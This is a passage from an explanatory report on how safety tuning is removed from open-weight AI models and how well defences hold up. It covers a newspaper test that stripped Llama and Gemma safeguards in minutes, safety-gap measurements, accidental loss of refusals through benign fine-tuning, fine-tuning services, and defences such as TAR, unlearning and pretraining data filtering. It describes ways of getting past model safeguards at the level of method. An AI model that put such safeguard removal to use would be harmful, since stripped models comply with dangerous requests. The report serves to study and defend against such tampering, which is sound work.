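The researchers in these studies are specialists, but in May 2026 the Financial Times tested what an ordinary person could do. Its reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's text-only Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times' reprint of the investigation, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the altered model then answered questions on subjects on which the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which is multimodal, also answered harmful written requests. Google replied that this kind of removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch.

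The investigation also reported that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. Both figures came from the software's developer, who has an obvious interest in his program looking popular. Even if the figures are exact, fewer than 13 million people may have downloaded the models, since one user or automated script can download the same file many times. The developer also told the newspaper that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

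Hugging Face's own listings provide another count. In May 2026 the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. This is better evidence of growth because it doesn't depend on one developer's records, but it still counts uploads, and one altered model can appear several times in different compressed formats. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some models twice. Altered models are a small share of the site. Gomes puts the total at over two million public models by 2025, which would make 6,000 about 0.3%.

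Neither number shows how many people use such models or what for. WYSU reports that some users are security researchers or police who want to simulate an attacker, and others have worse purposes.

The altered copies generally do what their makers promise. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent each of 27 models single written requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were versions stripped of their safety tuning, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests, though two models are a small sample. The pilot also found that tampering isn't always necessary. Across the test, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research.

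### Measuring the safety gap

A model that agrees to everything is not dangerous if it knows nothing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore combine two measurements. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on questions that test dangerous knowledge, and $c$ the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Their estimate of usable dangerous capability is the product:

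$$D = a \times c$$

The safety gap is $D$ for the model without its safeguards minus $D$ for the model as published. Suppose a hypothetical model has an accuracy of 0.60 and, as published, complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its $D$ is 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.03. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, $D$ becomes 0.57 and the gap is 0.54. Accuracy hasn't changed, so the whole gap comes from the rise in compliance.

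The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance before and after | $D$ before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, refuses well | 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.03 → 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Knows a lot, refuses badly | 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Guesses among four choices | 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.23 |

The gap in the middle row is half the gap in the top row, but the stripped model is equally dangerous in both. A small gap can therefore mean either that the safeguards are hard to remove or that they barely worked in the first place, and a reader needs both values of $D$ to tell which.

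Dombrowski and colleagues made their real measurements on text-only models from the Llama 3 family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but associated with knowledge of biological weapons. They measured compliance on a separate set of openly dangerous requests.

Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the stripped models complied with up to 95%. If compliance were 95% at both ends of the size range, $D$ would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. $D$ stayed below 0.05 for all the original models except Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more readily even with its safeguards in place.

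So the gap grows with size because bigger models know more and their refusals hide that knowledge. Someone who tested only the published versions would see almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to cover what the models can do after malicious fine-tuning.

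The score probably understates the growth because it includes lucky guesses. With four choices, a model that can answer 40% of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 55%, and one that can answer 80% scores 85%. By this estimate, the largest Llama can answer about twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest, although its accuracy is only about 1.5 times as high.

Other features of the measure may make it overstate the danger. It assumes that a model is as accurate on a dangerous request as on a harmless exam question. Some ways of removing safeguards also lowered the quality of the model's answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which $D$ doesn't capture because multiple-choice accuracy held up. But this loss was smaller in bigger models, and another removal method caused almost none. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same growth in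 $D$ with model size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, also text-only, but say that two families are too few to establish a general rule. Their shorter summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that their small training sets may not reveal everything a model can do without its safeguards.

Still, the gap between what a model does with its refusals and what it does without them depends mainly on its capability, and open-weight models are quickly becoming more capable. In August 2026 the UK's AI institute put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If refusals stay as easy to remove as they are now, the gap between models with and without them will widen with each release, even if no one invents a better way of removing them.

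### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. Many people who fine-tune a published model do not intend to make it dangerous. They want it to answer questions about insurance policies, for example, or understand a regional accent. The vision training had a similar effect on Llama 2 Chat, making its harmful answers to text prompts five times as common.

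Harmless fine-tuning usually weakens safety tuning less than deliberate tampering does. Hossain and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage in practice, because they reported the most damaging training run for each model, and a company adapting a model for its customers has no reason to look for that run.

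In audio models, the damage can be erratic. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three multimodal models on harmless recordings and then asked them harmful questions aloud. The table gives the share of harmful answers after training on recordings picked at random from one collection of spoken questions. The ranges cover three amounts of training data.

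| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% |

In one of its three runs Kimi-Audio became slightly safer, and in another its harmful answers increased sevenfold. A developer could fine-tune a model, check it and find nothing wrong, then add more data of the same sort and remove many of the model's refusals. With a worst-case selection of recordings, all still harmless, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers reached 87%. This shows how bad an accident could be, but doesn't predict what will usually happen.

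Accidental loss matters most when other people use the fine-tuned model. The company that fine-tuned it may publish it or build it into a product without knowing that it now answers requests the original refused. Unlike a malicious user, this company wants the refusals back. Roh and colleagues reduced harmful answers to nearly zero by giving the model a written safety instruction with each request, and also by screening the training data, but neither measure would stop someone who removed the refusals on purpose.

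### Do the changes carry over to pictures and sound?

Since one language network usually handles text, images and sound alike, damage to the refusals in that network should affect requests in every form.

In the three audio models, fine-tuning did not change the part that turns sound into embeddings, so the loss of safety came entirely from the language network. Roh and colleagues also found that the models still detected harmful speech but no longer refused it. They attribute this weakness to the models having learned to refuse through safety training on text, which no one had reinforced with spoken examples.

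Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful answer can weaken its safety on unrelated subjects, and text-only tests can understate the effect. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small multimodal model from Google, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects and had another AI model rate the worst of three answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The average score rose from about 1 to 71 on questions with images, and reached 41 on text-only questions.

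After the lightest retraining tested, the scores were 39 with images and about 1 without, so a tester who used only text would have judged the model undamaged. The paper reports the same score of 39, with the same margin of error, for a separate experiment using a different mix of data, so one of the two may be a mistake. However, the difference between images and text appears at every level of retraining. The ratings cover offensive and misguided answers in general, which are quite different from competent help with a weapon.

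There is some evidence about why damage spreads unevenly. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a search for the individual neurons that multimodal models depend on when they refuse. The search found between 48 and 130 in each model for written requests, but at most 9 for harmful images, and none in two of the models. The few image neurons appeared to respond to surface features of the test pictures rather than to harm itself. Refusals of images may be more diffuse than refusals of text, or they may be shallower. Either way, a change that disables one kind of refusal need not disable the other to the same degree.

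The effect of removing safety tuning is even harder to predict for requests that are harmful only when an image and text are combined. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found that when they applied techniques that remove refusals from text-only models, multimodal models either kept refusing these requests or stopped making sense. But their new technique lowered safety scores by up to 65 percentage points on two 7-billion-parameter models and left over 98% of the answers coherent.

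This evidence has large gaps. Hossain and colleagues tested only text models, and the safety-gap measurements also used written questions. Nobody seems to have measured how much dangerous capability a model without its safety tuning gains from being able to diagnose faults in someone's equipment from a photograph. Most of the multimodal models in these experiments are small, though Kimi K2.5 is a notable exception. For a model of Inkling's size that handles text, images and audio, the text results suggest that a determined expert could remove its refusals of written requests. It is unclear how many of its refusals of pictures and recordings this would also remove.

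### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

Many closed developers keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune their models for a fee. Gomes therefore argues that restrictions on open weights don't address the real weakness. Qi and colleagues' ten examples worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on Llama 2, so the risk extends to any model that outsiders can train, which by Gomes's account includes most commercial ones. Toh and Jain also cite a team that removed the RLHF protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the University of Waterloo laboratory behind the 21-model study, has said that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

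Gomes is right that further training can raise the odds of a harmful answer wherever the weights are stored, but their location affects how much control the provider has. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect an attack made through its service and revoke the customer's access. The customer has to upload the training data, which the provider can screen. The altered model then runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can test it, filter its answers and keep a record of its use.

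That reply holds only if the provider checks for misuse and can recognise it. Hossain and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers disguised harmful training data well enough to get it past a provider's checks. But a provider that misses the data can still catch the misuse later, because the customer must send every harmful request through the same company. When someone runs an altered open-weight model at home, no provider handles the requests.

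The altered model also stays on the provider's servers, so a customer who removes a hosted model's safety tuning cannot give copies away. The next person has to pay for the training and evade the checks again. Altered open-weight models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, according to figures the software's developer gave the Financial Times, and the people who downloaded them did not need to know how to alter a model.

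A provider can also respond to new research. After Qi and colleagues published their results, OpenAI could restrict fine-tuning or retire GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Meta could do neither for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

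## Can safety be built so that it survives publication?

A developer can't add protections to copies that people have already downloaded, so lasting protections have to be in the weights before release and survive further training. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Some take a model that already has dangerous skills and train it so that those skills stay hard to recover. Others leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the skills. Leaving material out has done much better in tests, but it seems to work only for specialised knowledge, and the main experiment used text-only models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

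### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) include simulated attacks in training, a method they call tampering attack resistance (TAR). They start with a text-only model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, they retrain it as an attacker would and measure how much of the harmful skill comes back. They then return to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that a similar attack would recover less of it.

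If $\theta$ stands for the weights, TAR looks for the $\theta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over several attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still bad at the harmful task. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model, before any attack, does well on ordinary text. The two $\lambda$s balance these terms, and for biology and cybersecurity the researchers set the $\lambda$ on the attack term to four times the other.

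The term for ordinary text has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the standard penalty for predicting the next token badly. $h_\theta(x)$ denotes the model's internal signals for a harmless text $x$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before this stage of training. The squared difference therefore penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text.

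TAR bases $L_{\text{TR}}$ on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions. Suppose there are only four possible next words. A model that gives each of them 25% has an entropy of 1.39, and one that gives a single word 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. TAR rewards high entropy after the attack, so that the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text stay close to guesses. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results with entropy than with the more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. With the reversed loss, the model did very badly for the first few steps of an attack and then recovered.

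An attack updates the weights many times, and it may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the result. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It calculates which change would improve the shifted model and applies that change to the original.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions like those behind the safety-gap measurements, where guessing earns 25%. The undefended model got 70.5% of the biology questions right. With TAR it got 28.1%, and after 26 attacks it averaged 35.2%, while models defended with four rival methods ended between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions, which covered biological, chemical and cyber knowledge.

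TAR did less for refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Unlearning, and what comes back

TAR's version for weapons knowledge begins with unlearning, training a finished model to lose one area of knowledge and keep the rest. The developer typically uses two sets of texts, one covering the knowledge to remove and the other covering knowledge to keep. Many methods scramble the model's internal signals for the first set and hold them steady for the second.

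Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight such methods, including TAR, to remove biology knowledge from the text-only Llama 3 8B Instruct. They gave each result an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{\text{drop in dangerous knowledge} - \text{drop in general ability}}{\text{largest possible drop in dangerous knowledge}}$$

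The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly and guessing would score 25%, so the largest possible drop is 45 points. A method called representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, lowered biology accuracy by 44 points and general ability by 1, for a score of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR lowered biology accuracy by 42 points but general ability by 38, for a score of (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09. The table lists these two methods and two others, with each model's accuracy on the biology questions before and after the most effective tampering.

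| Method | Accuracy before tampering | Accuracy after tampering | Conversation score out of 10 | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score is measured before anyone has tampered with the model, so it is a poor guide to what happens after publication. Representation rerouting scored highest, yet nearly all the knowledge came back after tampering. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model often had trouble writing fluently, which makes it less useful to honest users too. Che and colleagues found that attackers could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of further training, where each step is one update to the weights after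 a small batch of examples.

### From 5,000 steps to several hundred

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAR's developers originally claimed it resisted up to 5,000 training steps. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 study that weakened refusals with ten examples. To retest TAR, his team used the published model and the developers' own code to repeat three of the developers' attacks, each with 1,000 steps. They ran each attack five times because chance affects the results of training.

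In all three cases, the most successful run brought accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. Their figures were within the range of the new runs, so they had not misreported anything. But results of the same attack varied widely between runs, and an attacker can keep the best of several attempts. Averaging across attacks also made the method look stronger. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology evaluation, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and a high average is little evidence of how well the method resists the most effective attack.

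The retest also casts doubt on the word "unlearning". When Qi and colleagues retrained the TAR model on text that had nothing to do with weapons, most of its accuracy on the weapons-related questions returned. Since the new text could not have taught it the answers, the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. An earlier version of the TAR model scored near chance in the standard test format but above 45%, without any retraining, when the testers asked the same questions in a chat format. The developers fixed this in the next version, but that version was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

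A later version of the TAR paper thanks several of the testers and claims resistance to hundreds of steps. This agrees with *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to around several hundred steps at best. The comparison is rough because a step can include more data in one test than in another. Dan Hendrycks co-authored the 2026 paper and also worked on TAR.

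Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about refusals, finding that none of the defences they tested on text-only models withstood full-strength attacks. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before tampering, the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences cut Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models still became harmful after tampering.

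Some of these defences work against weaker attacks. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and used little harmful data. That could help a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but a determined attacker would just train for longer.

### Leaving the material out

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a finished model, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several text-only models from scratch, with and without documents on biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

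Their filter has two stages. A simple text search first looks for words from a list of biology terms, which the researchers had another AI model compile from about 24,000 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This step cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents using almost no computing power. A small language model then scores the rest for dangerous content, and the filter removes those above a threshold. The researchers trained this model on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish hazardous material from ordinary biology. Running it took an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model.

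The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the text search had flagged. That was 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it removed 5.0% of the documents instead of 9.4%.

A model can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the standard set of biology questions, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the four choices side by side.

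On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance level, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

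Like the 5,000 steps for TAR, these figures come from the developers, but they are more credible than TAR's. The attacks used more steps and more data than those in any earlier study the researchers compared, and the filtered models have no stored knowledge for brief training to uncover. The researchers have also published the models for others to attack. They acknowledge that different tampering might recover more, and one kind did raise scores on the easier multiple-choice test.

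O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about the subject. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

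### Handing the model the missing page

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them if someone provides them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

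How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model the right paper could also read that paper. This seems a good answer for a simple question, but it is less convincing for a long project, in which someone has to find the right papers, notice what they leave out and combine them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers on the web more easily than other people do, so a model trained on the subject may also search better than one without that training. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

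### Why a filter can't protect a refusal

The safety-gap formula has two factors, compliance and accuracy. Safety tuning lowers compliance, which tampering can easily restore, while filtering lowers accuracy. The invented models in the earlier table illustrate the difference. The knowledgeable model scored 0.57 without its refusals, and the one that only guesses scored 0.24.

Filtering training data can make a model's answers less accurate because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Without the documents that describe a laboratory procedure, a model can't easily reconstruct it from unrelated text such as novels. Refusing is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and models don't learn the opposite tendency, compliance, from any particular set of documents. To comply with a harmful request, a model only needs the general habit of doing as it is asked.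 It can learn that habit from recipes and homework help, which no developer would want to filter out.

The experimental evidence fits this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams, led by Maini and Li, that filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety tuning, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models and found that they were not consistently better at resisting tampering than unfiltered ones. Maini and Li suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to dispositions such as politeness or refusal, but not to scientific facts.

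Some kinds of knowledge are poor candidates for filtering. Much of the knowledge a model needs to attack a computer system is also needed to defend one, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

### The gpt-oss result

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found that one version of filtering was also ineffective in OpenAI's text-only gpt-oss, which went through fine-tuning tests before its release. gpt-oss is widely used, and the larger model had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

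It is hard to tell why the results differ, because developers' documents often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing the filtering took. The gpt-oss filter may have been too narrow. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed about one document in twelve, which is a lot for a company that sells a general assistant.

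Another possibility is that a larger, more capable model can learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as unanswered questions. If either is true, a result from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens may not apply to Inkling, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Filtering may still be useful, but given the gpt-oss result, a developer can't assume that a filter has worked without trying to retrain the model.

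### Pictures, sound and video

O'Brien and colleagues used only text in their experiments, and they include multimodal models in their list of future work. Their biology questions also don't test some skills that a real project might require, such as interpreting images.

Their filter used little computing because a text search cleared most documents before the classifier had to run. If the classifier had scored every document, it would have used about 10% of the computing instead of 0.83%, assuming documents of similar length. A text search can check a picture's caption but not the picture, and a diagram may show details that the caption leaves out, so a thorough developer would have to run a classifier on every image.

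Inkling's training data included more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. Checking only one frame per second of a million hours means classifying 3.6 billion frames. Speech is easier to check because software can transcribe it and search the text, but transcribing every hour still costs money.

A filter also has to cover every kind of training material, because one network learns from all of it. A procedure filtered out of the text could still reach the model through a recorded lecture. Casper and colleagues add that the developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

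Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Removing such images from training data is a widely accepted precaution. Many developers also block websites with a lot of adult content, but there is no common standard for this.

The reasoning about technical knowledge doesn't apply well to abusive images. In biology, a filtered model's answers are likely to be wrong and so of little help to an attacker, but an abusive image is itself the harm, whether or not it is accurate. Generators can also combine things they learned separately. A model that has never seen an illegal image may still have learned from legal sexual images of adults and from ordinary photographs of children, so filtering out only illegal material leaves much of the ability in place. Removing adult sexual material as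 well would leave the model less to combine, but it would also sacrifice some legal uses. Even then, someone with the published weights could train the model further on whatever the developer had left out.

### How much resistance is enough?

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can at most make this require a lot of fine-tuning and data.

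O'Brien and colleagues completed ten thousand steps in about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model of Inkling's size would cost more because it needs many more chips. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the skills and equipment to run more, so each additional step is a very small obstacle.

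The attack's 300 million tokens were also only about 0.06% of the 550 billion that the models had originally been trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues don't try to stop attackers who can afford a large fraction of the original training, because such attackers could build their own unprotected model. The experiment doesn't show where between 0.06% and that large fraction the protection would fail.

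Data may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. The biology documents in these experiments were part of a collection that, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble. A person able to collect and check that material would already know much of what the model could tell them. Filtering is therefore most useful against people without expertise, as long as no expert retrains the model and publishes the result.

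Qi and colleagues suggest treating such claims like the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of tampering a model resists and for how long. But a 15-minute rating is useful to a bank because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar has finished. Someone working on downloaded weights sets off no alarm and can take as long as they like.

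## What do researchers and other users gain from published weights?

Researchers who download a model's weights can, like attackers, keep a copy, work on it for as long as they like and change any part of it. Qi and colleagues' retest of TAR, for example, relied on the developers' published model and code. Researchers also need the weights to answer many other questions, but they can answer some without them, and for others they need the training data as well.

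### Three kinds of reproducibility

To rerun a published result, a researcher needs the weights, the test questions and the settings, so that they can put the same questions to the same model and compare the answers. To repeat the RLHF stage, the researcher also needs the checkpoint it started from (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), the preference data, the reward model and the training code. Repeating the whole training takes all the pretraining data, the code for every stage and enough computing power.

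Thinking Machines Lab reports that its Inkling model scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and 78.0% on the adversarial part of another called FORTRESS. Anyone with the hardware can check both figures by rerunning the tests. But the company released the finished model without an earlier checkpoint, preference data or training code, so nobody else can repeat the training that produced those scores.

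LLaVA-RLHF allows more, because Sun and colleagues released their code, model and data. Another team can rerun the RLHF stage from the same starting model with the same 10,000 human comparisons. It can't reproduce the model from scratch, because LLaVA-RLHF began from Vicuna, a tuned version of Meta's Llama, and Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data. Others can also apply published data and methods to different models, as Zhu and colleagues did when they retested Zhang and colleagues' MM-RLHF method.

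Very few multimodal releases allow all three. Apertus 1.5, a model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre that takes in text, images and audio, is one that does. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) link to the training code, the preference pairs and a list of every training dataset, all open to download. They also published five sets of weights from successive training stages of the 8-billion-parameter version, so outsiders can compare the model just before and just after preference training.

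| Release | Rerun a result | Repeat the preference training | Repeat the whole training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Yes | No | No |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high cost |

Cost seriously limits who can repeat the training. The smaller Apertus model learned to handle images and sound from about 4 trillion tokens. At the 5,474 tokens per second per chip that Xu and colleagues report for the first multimodal stage, that takes about 200,000 chip-hours, or $600,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. This excludes the 15 trillion tokens of text used to train the previous version, on which the new one builds. Few university groups could afford this, but they can still inspect the data and repeat the cheaper late stages.

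A developer can also publish the recipe and hold back the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of text-only models, provides weights for 16 of its models but only recipes and test results for another 48, because their weights were not cleared for release. Anyone who wants to examine one of those 48 has to train it first.

### Hosted models change and disappear

A study of a hosted model depends on the company that runs the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can undermine research, one of which is that the model can change under the same name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60%. A researcher who repeated a March experiment in June could have got a different result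 without making a mistake.

Outsiders also can't separate a hosted model's own behaviour from the effects of the filters, hidden instructions and web search around it. If a hosted system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from RLHF or from a filter, and someone studying how well RLHF works needs to know which.

Companies also retire old models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018 and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those 20,575 papers, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had deprecated (marked for retirement) by June 2026, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the provider had already shut down.

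These figures somewhat overstate the loss. A deprecated model may still run, and a paper that used five models can lose one and keep most of its results. For 1,348 papers, about 7% of the group, all of the closed models were gone. But only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers often can't tell what to rerun even if the model still exists. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be reproduced in full, partly because model versions had been retired.

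Publishing the weights solves most of this, but different chips and software can still change a model's answers slightly, and a hosting site can take the files down. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the date and source of a download and, if they can, to store a copy.

### What needs the weights

Researchers can answer some questions from a model's answers alone. For example, one recorded exchange is enough to show that a model can be talked into giving a dangerous answer, whoever runs the model. To explain why it gave that answer, researchers usually have to look inside the model.

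*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) is a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of about 550 papers that mentioned open language models, it identified 258 that used the models in ways that required the weights. About 67% of these fine-tuned a model, 27% examined a model's internal workings, and 27% compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and read the answers.

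The comparison shows what each kind of access is good for, but not how much research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model.

Changing a model's internals can show what causes its behaviour. If an internal signal tends to be strong when a model refuses, it may cause the refusal or only accompany it. Researchers can find out which by adding or removing the signal and checking whether the refusals change. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models from two years of a leading machine-learning conference, reports that most of this causal evidence came from open models. It also reports that most findings, about open and closed models alike, rested on correlation, so many researchers who could have intervened in a model evidently didn't. One AI system extracted the findings and another checked them, so the catalogue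 is more reliable for broad patterns than for exact counts.

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research uses open-weight models, and the nearest counts cover wider fields. In Dong and colleagues' collection, 53.6% of the papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found 157,446 papers using language models across all the sciences. Among those from the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of the papers that used one model family and 87.2% of those that used several.

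These numbers don't measure how much science depends on openness. Dunivin attributes the recent growth mainly to good Chinese models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, which happen to be open-weight, while the use of Meta's Llama fell. Many of those researchers may have chosen a model for its price or how well it handles Chinese. The models studied are also small. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' data had 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Inkling's size, and a result from a model that small may not hold for the largest ones.

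### What a blank picture does to refusals

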